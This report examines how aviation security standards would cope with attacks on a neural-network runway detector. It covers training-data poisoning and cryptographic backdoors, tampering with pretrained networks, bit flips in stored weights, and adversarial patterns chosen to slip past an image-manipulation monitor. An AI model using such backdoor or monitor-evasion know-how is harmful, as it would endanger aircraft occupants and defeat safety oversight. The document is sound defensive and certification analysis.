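"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" includes one construction that works on any classifier. The trainer adds a check for a valid digital signature. An attacker can then flip the classifier's answer by hiding such a signature in tiny changes to the input. A tester who can only submit inputs and observe outputs would have to forge a signature to find even one input that reveals the backdoor. The proof doesn't cover a tester who can read the parameters.

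Another construction hides a backdoor even from someone who inspects both the parameters and the training data. The trainer runs the prescribed program on clean data and tampers only with the random numbers the program uses. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems used in cryptography are hard to solve. It covers a simple learning method called random Fourier features, and there is a similar result for a type of network with one hidden layer. It therefore doesn't establish that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a deep network that processes camera images.

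The attacker controls the training in both constructions. Goldwasser and colleagues considered backdoors from data poisoning likely to be detectable, because existing statistical methods can find traces of them. The orange rectangle is a data-poisoning backdoor, so the theorem does not guarantee that it will go undetected.

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if an attacker can install a trigger rule using only labelled examples, the training procedure has learned the rule from them. A defender with equally many labelled examples can therefore recover the rule by running the same procedure. A rule too hard to learn this way also cannot be installed by poisoning. Experiments on four language models were consistent with the argument.

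However, the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which the runway detector's developer would have only after identifying the poisoned images or recording incidents in service. Kaneko also limits the result to reconstructing a trigger rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. The result is more useful to investigators than to certification testers, but investigators would need the original training images, which Part-IS doesn't require a company to keep.

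Another response is to remove backdoors without looking for them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved that this is possible for some tasks, even if the defender can't read the model's parameters. The method depends on mathematical structure in the true relation between inputs and answers, and the relation between a camera image and a runway's corners has no obvious such structure. The 2022 paper also analysed adding random noise to each input. That works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and enough noise to hide a 30-metre rectangle would probably hide the runway markings too.

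### Which rule would catch the orange rectangle

The aircraft risk assessment already includes the outcome, since analysts rate an undetected wrong position as catastrophic whatever its cause. The attack also fits the definition of an intentional unauthorized electronic interaction (IUEI) better than a painted pattern does, because the intruder modified information without permission. As a threat tree, it is:

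*T* = *D* and *G*

Here *T* is the wrong position, *D* means the altered data has shaped the approved network, and *G* means someone has put the trigger beside the runway. Whether an orange sheet counts as "electronic" no longer matters much, because *D* counts as electronic.

But analysts following the existing process have little reason to look for *D*, because the developer's image store lies outside the aircraft's security perimeter. The signature check doesn't detect the poisoning either, because the supplier signs the network after it has been poisoned. EASA's proposed objective IS-01 would include the image store in the assessment.

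The Aerospace Industries Association describes security assurance levels (SALs) as minimising the potential for vulnerabilities, intentional or not, throughout development and verification. That would include vulnerabilities an intruder creates by editing training images. However, applicants assign SALs to security measures, and the runway detector isn't one. Any SAL 3 requirements for the environment in which programmers build the signature check therefore don't automatically extend to a separate store of training images.

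The applicant could partly close this gap by claiming credit for a protection on the data, such as cryptographic fingerprints, and assigning that protection its own security assurance level (SAL). Fingerprints would still not reveal any change made to the data before the developer recorded them.

Software assurance under DO-178C would probably miss the backdoor. Its verification would show that the code on the landing computer produces the same outputs as the trained network, including the wrong ones. Tests derived from the 3-metre requirement would pass for the same reason the test set did. A companion standard, DO-330/ED-215, covers the qualification of software tools and, according to the Aerospace Industries Association, provides assurance that a tool performs a process as well as a person would. But a training program with no defects would still learn from the false labels.

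Designers sometimes guard against software faults by running two systems built in different ways. This may not protect against poisoning if both systems learned from the same images. Khan and Abusaqer used the same white square against three quite different kinds of classifier, and it worked on all of them.

The data checks in learning assurance offer a much better chance. EASA's *Concept Paper* calls for data management that addresses the correctness, completeness and representativeness of data sets. To check correctness, the developer could have independent staff label a random sample of *s* images again. If 1% of the labels are false, the chance that the sample includes at least one is:

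1 − 0.99*ˢ*

A sample of 300 images would contain three false labels on average, and the chance of it containing at least one is about 95%. A discrepancy of 25 metres would be hard to overlook.

The response depends on who reviews the result. A quality engineer might correct the three labels, record a 1% error rate and accept the rest of the data. A security analyst would ask why all three images contained an orange rectangle and search for other images with one. A check designed to find mistakes can therefore uncover the attack without anyone recognising it. Checking the sample would find nothing if the attacker left the labels correct, as in an attack on object detectors that Liu and colleagues cite.

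Checks for completeness are less useful. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a public set of runway images and defines the conditions that such a set should cover. These include distances of up to 6 kilometres, a range of approach angles, good weather and standard markings at the runway threshold. A developer could cover all of these conditions without including an orange rectangle.

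Some training methods are mathematically guaranteed to withstand a limited amount of poisoning. One approach, which *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) describes among earlier work, divides the data into groups and trains a separate model on each. If a developer trains 51 networks this way and uses the median of their outputs, an attacker has to corrupt at least 26 groups to control the result, so 25 altered images are not enough. The guarantee does not cover 500 altered images spread across all the groups. Dividing the data would also leave each network fewer than 1,000 images to learn from.

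The information security management system (ISMS) is the only one of these requirements already in force that directly covers the image store. An approved developer must be able to detect an intrusion there, and access logs might show one account editing 500 images in a night. Logs are less useful when the attacker is a labeller, because editing labels is part of the job. A bribed labeller could leave the images unaltered and mislabel only those that already showed some distinctive object.

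### Public data and pretrained networks

The example so far assumes that the developer owns its data. Real images of landings are scarce, so Bougacha and colleagues generated about 110,000 images from three online globes and two flight simulators. The team, which included researchers from Airbus, Thales and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, calculated the labels automatically from the coordinates of each runway's corners.

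They started with an open database of runway coordinates, which were often wrong by several metres. They replaced these coordinates with measurements from overhead images to improve accuracy, but this would also remove any that an attacker had falsified in the database.

The corrected coordinates are a more attractive target. Changing them for a single runway, for every image source, would shift the labels in up to about 150 images. The scenery around that airport could then act as the trigger, so the attacker would not need an orange sheet. Bougacha and colleagues train on half the airports and test on the other half, so that a network can't score well by memorizing places. This is good practice, but an attacked airport in the training half would never appear in the tests. Whether 150 images would be enough to install such a backdoor is unknown.

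Data collected from the open web is easier for an attacker to reach. Some large image collections are published as lists of web addresses, so whoever controls an address can change the picture after the list is published. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of one such collection, LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images, for about $60. A developer training a network to recognize runways would have little use for most of the collection, but might start from a network that someone else trained on it.

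Developers often begin with a pretrained network. Ahmari and colleagues started from one trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, and Liu and colleagues describe the practice as common for object detectors. The downloaded parameters could contain a backdoor even if all of the developer's own images are clean.

Further training on clean images may weaken a backdoor, but how much is hard to predict. Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, and in most cases the attack still hid more than 40% of marked signs from the detectors. A developer of a runway detector would use far more images, and Souly and colleagues found that continued clean training gradually reduced one of their backdoors. However, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can persist through further training.

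The publisher of a pretrained network also has more power than someone who edits labels, because it controls the training program, the random numbers and the parameters. The proofs of undetectable backdoors assume an attacker with this much control, and Kaneko's reassuring result doesn't apply to such an attacker.

The protections therefore depend heavily on how the backdoor got in:

| Route | Access logs and data fingerprints | Independent relabelling of a sample | Tests on held-out images |
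|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder edits stored images and labels | Good chance | Good chance | Poor chance |
| Authorised labeller mislabels chosen images | Poor chance, since the edits look normal | Good chance | Poor chance |
| Someone falsifies runway coordinates before the developer downloads them | None | Good chance if the checkers use another source | Poor chance if the airport is only in the training set |
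| Publisher hides a backdoor in a pretrained network | None | None | Poor chance |

Aviation has a similar difficulty with commercial off-the-shelf parts, which manufacturers buy without seeing how the supplier developed them. According to RTCA's minutes, EASA pressed for guidance on such parts in December 2025, citing service history and Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, as two examples of applicants' differing approaches. The committee did not set up a group to write the guidance and left the subject on its action list.

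EASA's examples, service history and Common Criteria evaluation, were meant for components in general and would not work well for a pretrained network. Service history is persuasive when faults appear at random, but a backdoor can stay dormant through years of normal use. Pallakonda and colleagues found that their poisoned agents looked normal on standard benchmarks. Common Criteria evaluators examine a product's stated security functions, and a network that recognises shapes in photographs has none. A manufacturer could avoid the problem by training from scratch, but would need more data and computing time.

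### Whether controlled data collection is enough

Poisoning is arguably a small threat to certified aircraft. Souly and colleagues were mainly concerned with models that learn from public web pages, which anyone can edit. They noted that there is less research on how practical it is to attack fine-tuning data through contractors. A manufacturer of landing systems can film its own approaches with known cameras on known flights, limit who handles the images and record every change.

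Recorded flights also allow a much stronger check than relabelling a sample. If the aircraft logged an accurate satellite position with each frame, the developer could calculate where the runway corners should be and automatically check every label against the result. In the example, all 500 false labels would differ from the flight record by 25 metres. To avoid detection, the intruder would also have to falsify the flight record to match the labels.

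The attack also requires patience, because the altered images have to remain in the data until the developer trains the final version, and the network then has to pass certification. Someone then has to put the trigger in view of an approaching aircraft that has no independent check on its position. A criminal with that much access might find an easier way to cause harm. None of the experiments described here poisoned data that a manufacturer was using for a certified product.

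These arguments depend on controls that the product rules don't currently require. The applicant would have to show that the flight record exists, that few people can change it and that the comparison covers every image. Developers may need simulated images for fog or for airports they can't visit, and those images have no flight record. A trusted employee who manages both the images and the record could alter them together.

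For a catastrophic threat condition, an applicant cannot dismiss an attack because it seems unlikely, and must provide evidence that it would be very difficult. Controlled data collection could provide much of that evidence for a network trained from scratch on recorded flights, but none for parameters that the developer downloaded, because there is no flight record to compare them with.

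## Tampering with models, and retraining after certification

A runway detector trained on clean data can still become dangerous if someone changes its parameters on the way to the aircraft or aboard it. Any difference between those parameters and the clean version the developer approved is a warning of tampering. The same comparison can't reveal poisoned training data, because its effects are already in the approved version.

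### From the training server to the landing computer

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes the first part of the route for a network that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off. The team, from Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, exported the trained network to a neutral file format. A script then extracted the parameters for a binary file, separate from the code that runs the network.

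After that, the file would travel like other aircraft software. The supplier signs it and sends it to the airline, which stores it until a mechanic installs it with a data loader, a portable or built-in device for putting software on aircraft computers. Someone could tamper with the file at any step:

| Step | Possible tampering | Existing protection |
|---|---|---|
| Training server | Edit or replace the saved parameters | Access controls; a hash recorded when the network passes its tests |
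| Conversion | Alter the script so that it writes different parameters | Configuration control of the script; comparison of the two networks' outputs |
| Signing | Steal the key, or trick the supplier into signing an altered file | Restricted access to the key; a hash check before signing |
| Distribution | Swap the file on a server, on a disc or in transit | Signature check when the airline receives the file |
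| Airline's library and data loader | Alter the stored file or the loader itself | Signature check just before loading; loaders hardened against attack |
| Landing computer | Change the parameters in storage or memory | Signature check at installation; checksum at power-on |

A hash, or cryptographic fingerprint, is a short number calculated from a file. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different hash. A digital signature ties the hash to the supplier's secret key.

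Tampering is harder to detect during conversion, because the file legitimately changes and its old hash no longer applies. Valot and colleagues therefore required the converted network to give exactly the same outputs as the trained one on their test data. Eight of the nine configurations they tried passed, and the ninth failed because its processor rounded some sums differently. An exact comparison catches even small changes in those outputs, but it would miss a backdoor added during conversion if the test data didn't contain its trigger. The developer could also convert the network again on a separate machine and compare the two files.

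The Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), in *Civil Aviation Software Cybersecurity Recommendations* (2022), recommends that companies check software signatures on receipt and again just before loading, and refers them to the ARINC series of aviation standards. ARINC 835, now in its 2025 edition, SAE's *ARINC 835-2 Guidance for Security of Loadable Software Parts Using Digital Signatures*, covers signatures that protect software all the way from the supplier to the aircraft. ARINC 827 describes a signed digital "crate" intended for a single transfer, so an airline that relies on it for the whole journey must keep the crate intact until the final check.

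Data loaders that meet ARINC 645-1 can verify these signatures and keep security logs. They should also refuse a file if the supplier has revoked the certificate behind its signature, for example after a thief steals the signing key. The loader may need an up-to-date list of revoked certificates to detect this, and the airline decides how old that list may be. If the airline accepts lists up to 30 days old, a loader might accept the thief's files for a month.

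### Why tampering suits the existing rules

Tampering with a model's parameter file is an unauthorized modification of information, so it clearly meets RTCA's definition of an intentional unauthorized electronic interaction (IUEI), whereas a painted pattern may not.

The protections also work without anyone understanding the network, because the signature check only has to reject any file that differs from the one the supplier signed. Training labels have no comparable reference to check against, since the developer may not know which labels are correct.

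The rules fit machine learning less well before the model is signed. If an intruder replaces the parameters on the training server and the developer then signs them, the altered model will pass every later signature check. Part-IS covers that server, and the developer can catch the substitution by comparing the file's hash with the one it recorded during testing.

### Weak points on the ground

According to RTCA's minutes of September 2025, Delta gave a presentation on data loaders to the committee that maintains the security standards. Delta described security between supplier and airline as well covered, but said there was still a gap in security between airline and aircraft, including controls on the loaders.

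The committee recorded a second gap for data leaving the aircraft through a loader. This matters for learned components because a signature protects a file from changes but doesn't hide its contents, so someone who copied the runway detector's parameters would have white-box access to the network.

In June 2025, RTCA recorded a concern about ground equipment that communicates with an aircraft's data loader without meeting DO-355. Participants blamed poor communication between manufacturers, airlines and equipment suppliers. By December, according to RTCA, airlines said they were struggling to secure their ground equipment and information systems. They cited poor access control, a lack of hardening and vulnerabilities in end-of-life products.

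Older aircraft computers are another weak point because some lack the hardware to check a signature. For those computers, someone has to check the file off the aircraft before loading it. EASA's representative said additional technical measures might be needed where signing isn't immediately feasible.

This weakens the threat tree for the landing computer. The attacker originally needed control of a laptop (*L*), a way past the network filter (*F*), and either a defeated signature check or a stolen key. If the laptop itself performs the signature check, control of the laptop also defeats the check. The threat condition *T* then requires only:

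*T* = *L* and *F*

The file still has a signature, but the attacker now needs two events instead of three.

Even airlines with modern equipment have trouble checking signatures. AIA lists three widely used signing methods, including one from Airbus and one from Boeing, so an airline with a mixed fleet may need several tools. Airlines wrote to the committee about verification, and a Honeywell participant called for a universal tool. A GE Aerospace participant explained that DO-355 can't settle the matter because it can't specify a signature format, even though it is an acceptable means of compliance (AMC). ARINC 835 describes formats but isn't an AMC.

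The Honeywell participant also said that current documents do not address databases adequately. Whether this affects the runway detector depends partly on what kind of file holds its parameters.

### Software, a database or configuration data

Trained parameters could fall into any of three existing categories. If they are software, DO-178C obliges the developer to trace them to requirements, a task Dmitriev and colleagues considered practically impossible.

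Valot and colleagues instead treat the network's weights as configuration data, known in DO-178C as a parameter data item. Such data affects what the software does without changing its executable code, and the developer manages it separately. The developer must show that the code can handle the structure and attributes of any permitted parameter file, so the team limited the total size of the weights and used a mathematical method to check that calculations would stay in range. Retraining the network within those limits would leave the code's records unchanged.

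The developer still has to verify the behaviour the parameters produce, and Valot and colleagues did so statistically. On 2,110 test samples, their network's average error was 1.9% of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight, against a limit of 3%. They assumed the function was DAL C. An average error on ordinary flights is useful safety evidence, but it doesn't cover inputs chosen by an attacker.

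Aeronautical database standards are a poor match for model weights, because surveyors can measure where a runway begins and correct a false entry, but nobody can measure the right value for a weight. The FAA's June 2026 status report lists DO-200C on aeronautical databases and DO-394 on altering aeronautical data (FAA, 2026). The agency plans to publish the accompanying advisory circular in September 2027.

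The runway detector depends on a real database, however, because conventional software needs each runway's dimensions to calculate the aircraft's position. Someone could multiply all those dimensions by 4/3 without changing the neural network or its signature. The software would then calculate that an aircraft 3 kilometres from the runway was 4 kilometres away, and would overestimate the aircraft's height by a third.

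| If the parameters are | Evidence for their content | Effect of retraining | Security of loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | DO-178C, including tracing that weights can't satisfy | New software version | Existing signing and loading guidance |
| Configuration data | Separate verification of the data with the code | Code records can stay the same | Should be the same, since DO-178C covers the file |
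| A database | Database standards written for facts about the world | New data release | Thin guidance |

The choice could affect protection in service, because the scope of DO-355A, as reproduced by GlobalSpec, includes only airborne software that can affect safety. An airline could read this as excluding a parameter file labelled as a database. AIA avoids the problem by counting aviation databases as software in its signing recommendations. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) observes that a neural network's parameters are at least as important as the code that processes them, so it is sensible to count them as software too.

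### What a few altered bits can do

Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, ruined networks by changing one or two stored bits. Their simulated attacker could write to the parameters but had no images and could not run the network. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier with about 25 million parameters, changing two bits reduced accuracy by 99.8%, so a network that had been right on 80% of images would then be right on about 0.16%. Changing one or two bits also crippled two networks that locate objects in images, a task closer to finding a runway than image classification is.

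A computer typically stores each weight *w* as a sign bit *s*, an exponent *e* and a fraction *m*:

*w* = (−1)*ˢ* × 2*ᵉ*⁻¹²⁷ × (1 + *m*/2²³)

Flipping the sign bit of a weight *w* turns it into −*w*. For an input *x*, this changes the sum the weight feeds into by −2*wx*, so flipping the signs of the largest weights does the most damage.

A simple edge detector subtracts the brightness of one pixel from that of its neighbour. Its output is 0 on evenly lit tarmac with a brightness of 0.5, and 0.6 at the edge of a white marking, where the values might be 0.9 and 0.3. If the sign of one weight flips, the detector adds the two values and gives 1.0 on plain tarmac and 1.2 at the marking, so later layers receive a strong signal almost everywhere. Flipping both signs would do less harm, because the detector would still give 0 on tarmac and −0.6 at the edge. Galil and colleagues found this kind of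 cancellation in real networks, so they changed only one weight per filter.

The damage depends heavily on which bits are flipped. In many networks, flipping as many as 100,000 random sign bits did not consistently reduce accuracy. In ShuffleNetV2, a small network, one well-chosen flip in the first ten layers cut accuracy by 93.9%, while one in the last ten cut it by 0.01%. Safety tests that use random memory errors could therefore make a network look much more resistant to an attacker than it is. Protecting a small fraction of the most sensitive bits made the networks more resistant.

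Earlier attacks needed more changes and more information. *BitFlipScope* (2025) cites one that used gradients to choose 13 bits to flip, which reduced another classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%.

For the runway detector, a redirected network is more dangerous than a ruined one because it could give a plausible wrong position. A ruined network's wildly wrong corners probably wouldn't fit the shape of a runway, so the landing computer could reject them and warn the crew. *BridgeHammer* (2026) describes an earlier attack, OneFlip, in which changing one bit could be enough to install a backdoor in some models.

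Changing only the intended bits is harder on real hardware. One method, Rowhammer, flips bits in memory by rapidly accessing neighbouring cells. According to *ROBBIN* (2026), earlier backdoor designs did not fully account for the other bits that Rowhammer flips on a particular device. These extra flips can weaken the backdoor or reduce the network's ordinary accuracy, which might reveal the attack.

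An attacker who can write to the landing computer's memory could also alter its conventional code. These experiments therefore matter most where the designer protects the parameters less carefully than the code.

### After the signature check

A signature check at loading confirms that the landing computer received the file the supplier signed, but it can't detect later changes in storage or memory. Valot and colleagues add a checksum that the aircraft's computer verifies at power-on, before it runs the network. This catches accidental damage to the stored file. But an ordinary checksum uses no secret key, so an attacker who can rewrite both the parameters and the reference value can make them match. Checking the stored file against the supplier's signature at every power-on would be stronger.

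Neither check covers changes to working memory during a flight. The landing computer could recalculate the hash of the parameters in memory every minute while the runway detector is active, but a change made just after one check might still go undetected for most of a minute near touchdown. The limit on the total size of the weights wouldn't detect a flipped sign, because 0.8 and −0.8 are the same size.

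Old versions also keep their valid signatures. If the supplier retrains the network to remove a weakness, an attacker with access to a loader could reinstall the previous version, which would pass the signature check. So the landing computer or the airline also has to check that the version is still approved for that aircraft.

Data can become corrupted after loading without an attacker. In November 2025, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to flight controls on A320-family aircraft. EASA attributed the susceptibility to a software update in one of the onboard computers. Neither announcement concerned a neural network, but the case shows that verifying a file's authenticity does not ensure its data stays intact after loading.

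### Retraining with identical code

Suppose a runway detector has been in service for two years when its developer retrains it with 5,000 additional images of snow-covered runways. The code stays the same, but every parameter may change. The applicant then needs a change impact analysis.

AIA's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity Change Impact Assessment and Affected areas Recommendations Report* (2022) describes how engineers usually analyse changes. They identify what the change alters directly and what else it may affect, classify its importance, and choose the necessary design and test work. DO-326A instead based the required documents on the severity of the changed product's threat conditions, so the paperwork didn't reflect the size of the change. Analysts also needed the product's threat conditions, which might not have been identified for older aircraft because nobody had assessed their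 security.

AIA's criticism led to the revised change analysis in DO-326B/ED-202B. AIA wanted the new guidance to match other engineering disciplines and to work for aircraft with or without an earlier security assessment. When EUROCAE (2024) opened the draft for comment, it also cited the need for a minimum set of activities for changes that bring a security threat to a product certified without security specifications. The FAA plans to cite DO-326B in AC 20-200.

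The first step is to classify the snow update. Under EASA's *AMC/GM to Part 21* (2020), a change is major on security grounds if it may allow unauthorised electronic access and the applicant needs to mitigate the risk of an unsafe condition. EASA's examples all involve a connection, service or security control between a more controlled and a less controlled part of the aircraft's network. New parameters change none of these, so the update might not count as major for security. EASA could still classify it as major because of its effect on landing performance, but security specialists might not review it.

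They should, because only part of the security evidence survives:

| Evidence | After retraining with identical code |
|---|---|
| Security scope and perimeter | Survives if the file reaches the aircraft by the same route |
| Threat conditions and their severity | Survives if the aircraft uses the position in the same way |
| Tests of the signature check and network filter | Survives |
| Proof that calculations stay in range | Survives if the new parameters meet the limits |
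| Hash, signature and configuration records | Redo |
| Comparison of the trained and converted networks | Redo |
| Checks for training-data poisoning | Redo for new images and labels; keep for old ones whose hashes still match |
| Tests with adversarial inputs | Redo |
| Difficulty rating for attacks on the network | Redo |

The evidence that remains valid after retraining mostly concerns conventional protections. Tests with adversarial inputs have to start again because a pattern that the old network resisted may fool the new one. The developer should rerun the patterns that fooled the old network, but must also search for new patterns because testers chose the earlier ones for the old network's weaknesses.

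A designer can reduce this work by relying on equipment that stays the same when the network is retrained, such as the satellite navigation monitor. Engineers would have to check whether the retrained detector causes more false warnings, but the argument that the monitor limits an attacker's effect would still hold.

### Keeping the detector secure in service

The in-service security standard, DO-355A/ED-204A, includes technical measures such as checking signatures, as well as operational and management measures. It also covers the ground equipment and information systems that affect aircraft security.

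The FAA and EASA use DO-355A/ED-204A differently. According to RTCA's December 2025 minutes, the FAA expects an airline to submit a completed DO-355A checklist with its initial security program. EASA described ED-204A as a collection of proposed measures to apply only if the aircraft manufacturer asks for them. If the manufacturer forgot to request regular checks of the runway detector's parameters, a US airline might notice the omission while completing the checklist. A European airline would be more likely to find it through its Part-IS risk assessment.

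RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 216* (2026) schedules the next edition, DO-355B, for September 2027. The committee intends the new edition to clarify responsibilities and add objectives to address gaps users have reported. The committee had not finished defining the scope in December 2025, so DO-355B could still include parameter files.

Suppose researchers discover that a certain pattern beside a runway shifts the detector's output. The airline can't retrain the network, and installing unapproved parameters could make the aircraft unairworthy. It has several other options:

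- report the problem to the aircraft manufacturer and the authority
- stop using the detector for automatic landings, or allow them only when the navigation monitor has a satellite position
- keep any images and logs from suspicious approaches
- reinstall an earlier version, if the manufacturer confirms that it lacks the weakness and the authority allows it

The airline needs clear instructions to choose between these. In June 2025, a Southwest Airlines participant told the committee that security information Honeywell provides to aircraft manufacturers doesn't reach operators. A warning from the runway detector's supplier could likewise fail to reach the airline.

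If the weakness makes the aircraft unsafe, the authority can issue an airworthiness directive. The FAA sent its order for the Bombardier network locks to all known US owners and operators before publishing it (*Airworthiness Directives; Bombardier Inc. Airplanes*, 2026).

In the A320 case, EASA issued its emergency directive on 28 November 2025, only 29 days after the JetBlue flight that revealed the problem. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reported that operators of some 6,000 aircraft had to make sure the affected computers were serviceable before further flights. Airbus already had software and hardware protections, whereas a runway detector with no safe earlier version might need months of retraining. In the meantime, an airline that used the detector only for landings in fog could fly without it, but would have to divert or cancel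 flights in poor visibility.

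## Whether security ratings and tests work for learned components

If an authority agrees that an attack on a neural network belongs in the security assessment, the applicant must still score how difficult the attack is. ED-203A bases the score on preparation, window of opportunity and execution. Much of the work of attacking a conventional flight computer depends on access to the equipment. With a neural network, an attacker can do most of the work on a copy or a similar network and reuse the result many times.

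### How a copy changes the score

RTCA and EUROCAE sell their scoring tables, so a published scheme from another industry is easier to examine. ISO/SAE 21434, a security standard for road vehicles, uses five factors, which *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) lists as elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the component, window of opportunity and equipment. A lower score means an easier attack. Having a copy affects all five:

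| Factor | Effect of having a copy of the runway detector, or a similar network |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | The attacker can spend months on the design without going near an airport |
| Expertise | One specialist designs the pattern, and anyone can paint it |
| Knowledge | A used unit may yield the parameters, and a similar public network may be close enough |
| Window of opportunity | Only placing the pattern requires access to the site |
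| Equipment | An ordinary computer for the design, then paint or a projector |

An attack can require an expert and still be highly feasible. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) gives a worked example in which an attack takes an expert 14 days with standard equipment, public information and unlimited opportunity, and it rates the attack's feasibility as high. An attacker who used a second-hand runway detector to design an adversarial pattern would be in much the same position.

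How well attacks carry over from one network to another is uncertain. Xie and colleagues' umbrella patterns worked on drones whose networks the team had never seen, but this result doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed against a runway detector.

Scores also tend to describe a single attempt, whereas a painted pattern gets a new attempt with every landing. If it misleads the detector on a fraction *p* of approaches, and the approaches are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* landings is:

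1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A pattern with a 1% chance of working on each approach has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 approaches, though an analyst who saw it fail 99 times in testing might have called it unreliable.

A score can also go out of date when someone publishes a better attack. RTCA's December 2025 minutes record a debate about this problem in a risk assessment method for airlines. The method bases the likelihood of a threat on the attacker's capability and leaves out changes in technology, mainly because airlines have to repeat the assessment every six months. A manufacturer's rating may have to last much longer than six months.

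### One attack, two ratings

Suppose an authority has accepted a painted pattern beside the runway as a threat scenario, and the aircraft has no navigation monitor. Two analysts rate the attack with the illustrative scheme used for the landing computer. The scheme gives up to 10 points per factor and requires 24 points for a catastrophic threat condition, 18 for a hazardous one and 12 for a major one.

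| Factor | First analyst's assumption | Points | Second analyst's assumption | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The parameters are secret, so the attacker needs an insider | 9 | The attacker buys a used unit or works from a similar network | 4 |
| Window | Airport staff notice the pattern within hours | 7 | The pattern is on private land and stays for weeks | 4 |
| Execution | The attacker needs a specialist and test flights | 9 | A specialist has already published the software | 4 |
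| Total | | 25 | | 12 |

An undetected wrong position is catastrophic, so the first rating is acceptable, but the second is far too low because it would be just enough for a major condition. The detector and the pattern are the same in both analyses, so the analysts disagree only about the attacker.

Both analysts have grounds for their ratings. The first could cite the printed decals of Shrestha and colleagues, which failed in all 21 physical tests at the intended distances, and the second could cite the umbrellas. If the first analyst changed only the assumption about preparation, the total would fall from 25 to 20, which is still too low for a catastrophic condition. The approval would then depend on whether an attacker can get a usable copy.

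It is safer to assume that an attacker can learn the network in detail. In *Guidelines and Considerations Around ED-203A / DO-356A Security Refutation Objectives*, a report for a UK aerospace research project, Butcher (2021) warns against relying on attackers having only black-box access, particularly where they could reverse-engineer the code. If a product contains a public software library, attackers can study that library in full. Likewise, if a runway detector was built from a public pretrained network, they can study that network. An applicant who assumes this gets few points for secrecy and needs evidence that the detector resists an attacker who knows it well.

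### SAL objectives applied to a model

The runway detector is not a security measure, so it doesn't get a security assurance level (SAL). However, an ED-203A objective that Butcher quotes requires applicants to identify vulnerabilities in "security measures and assets" and evaluate their effect on safety. The detector is an asset, so its weaknesses belong in the record of vulnerabilities.

The standard also notes that people may know about a bug for years before anyone recognises it as a vulnerability. Butcher infers that applicants should treat all known bugs as potential vulnerabilities. For a neural network, that would include ordinary test failures. A runway detector that meets its accuracy limit on 99.4% of 10,000 test images has 60 known failures, and an attacker could start from any of them. A programmer can usually fix a bug in conventional code, but retraining to correct those 60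 images may create errors in others. So the applicant would more often have to protect the detector with another measure, limit the effect elsewhere in the aircraft, or justify accepting the risk.

Learned components can also be security measures. Suppose a manufacturer adds a second neural network, the image monitor, which looks for signs of manipulation in each camera frame and warns the pilots. The applicant relies on this monitor in the risk assessment, so it needs SAL. Wind River's *A Security Strategy for Avionics Systems*, a software vendor's guide to DO-356A, lists the types of activity involved, and most have some meaning for a learned component:

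| Activity | Does it work for the image monitor? |
|---|---|
| Planning and configuration management | Yes, with larger data sets to control |
| Security requirements | Partly: "detect manipulated images" is easy to write, but nobody can list all such images |
| Security design | Partly: it can define interfaces and isolation, but can't explain what the weights do |
| Implementation | Only for the code that runs the network |
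| Security verification | Partly: engineers can test the manipulations they have listed |
| Vulnerability identification | Yes, but there is no catalogue of dangerous weights to check against |
| Refutation | Yes, though methods are less settled than for code |
| Deployment and monitoring in service | Yes, including a watch for newly published attacks |

An applicant could meet the objective in the implementation row without learning much about the model's security. ED-203A requires source code to conform to security coding standards, which exclude programming constructs that often cause vulnerabilities. A few hundred lines of matrix arithmetic could easily meet those standards even if the model's weights contained a backdoor.

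### A high SAL on a low-DAL item

The image monitor's safety grade could be much lower than its security grade. If the monitor raises a false alarm, the pilots compare the runway position with their other instruments. Analysts might rate that effect as minor, which would make the monitor DAL D. If an attacker gets a misleading image past the monitor, the result could be catastrophic, so the analysts might assign SAL 3.

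In September 2025 the FAA gave the committee its position on this combination, which RTCA's minutes call "High SAL - Low DAL". The applicant should describe how the protections stop an attacker from bypassing the security control and maintain isolation, and how the control prevents an attack from spreading to the rest of the aircraft. The control must also meet its intended objective in the low-DAL system. The FAA said this might require a project issue paper and that it was open to other methods.

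A conventional filter can meet these conditions with familiar engineering, and so can the image monitor for the conditions about isolation and stopping an attack from spreading. Wind River describes operating systems that use a processor's memory controls to separate programs and let data pass between them only through defined channels. If the monitor can output only "normal" or "suspicious", an attacker who takes control of it has little chance of reaching other computers.

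Bypassing is harder to define. An attacker normally bypasses a filter by finding a route around it or crashing it, but the image monitor can receive every frame, work as built, and still classify a manipulated frame as normal. Isolation doesn't prevent this, because the wrong output is sent through a permitted channel.

The intended objective is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose the monitor detects 99% of manipulated images in tests. An attacker with copies of the monitor and the runway detector could generate 300 patterns that fool the detector, then try them on the monitor. The monitor would miss about three, and the attacker would paint one of those. The 99% rate was measured on patterns that weren't selected for evading the monitor, so it is little help in predicting whether the monitor would detect the painted one.

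Dmitriev and colleagues argued that a network can comply with DO-178C at DAL D, but the SAL brings its own objectives for requirements, design and verification. Blecken and colleagues point out that meeting the safety objectives doesn't remove the need for separate security evidence. An applicant could therefore have an acceptable safety case for the image monitor at its low DAL but no accepted way to support SAL 3.

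If the image monitor only stored suspicious frames for later analysis, the applicant probably couldn't count it as protection for that landing. According to RTCA, Stefan Schwindt of GE Aerospace stressed the difference between security measures and detection mechanisms at the June 2025 meeting. Others agreed that security logging supports investigation after an event and isn't a preventive measure.

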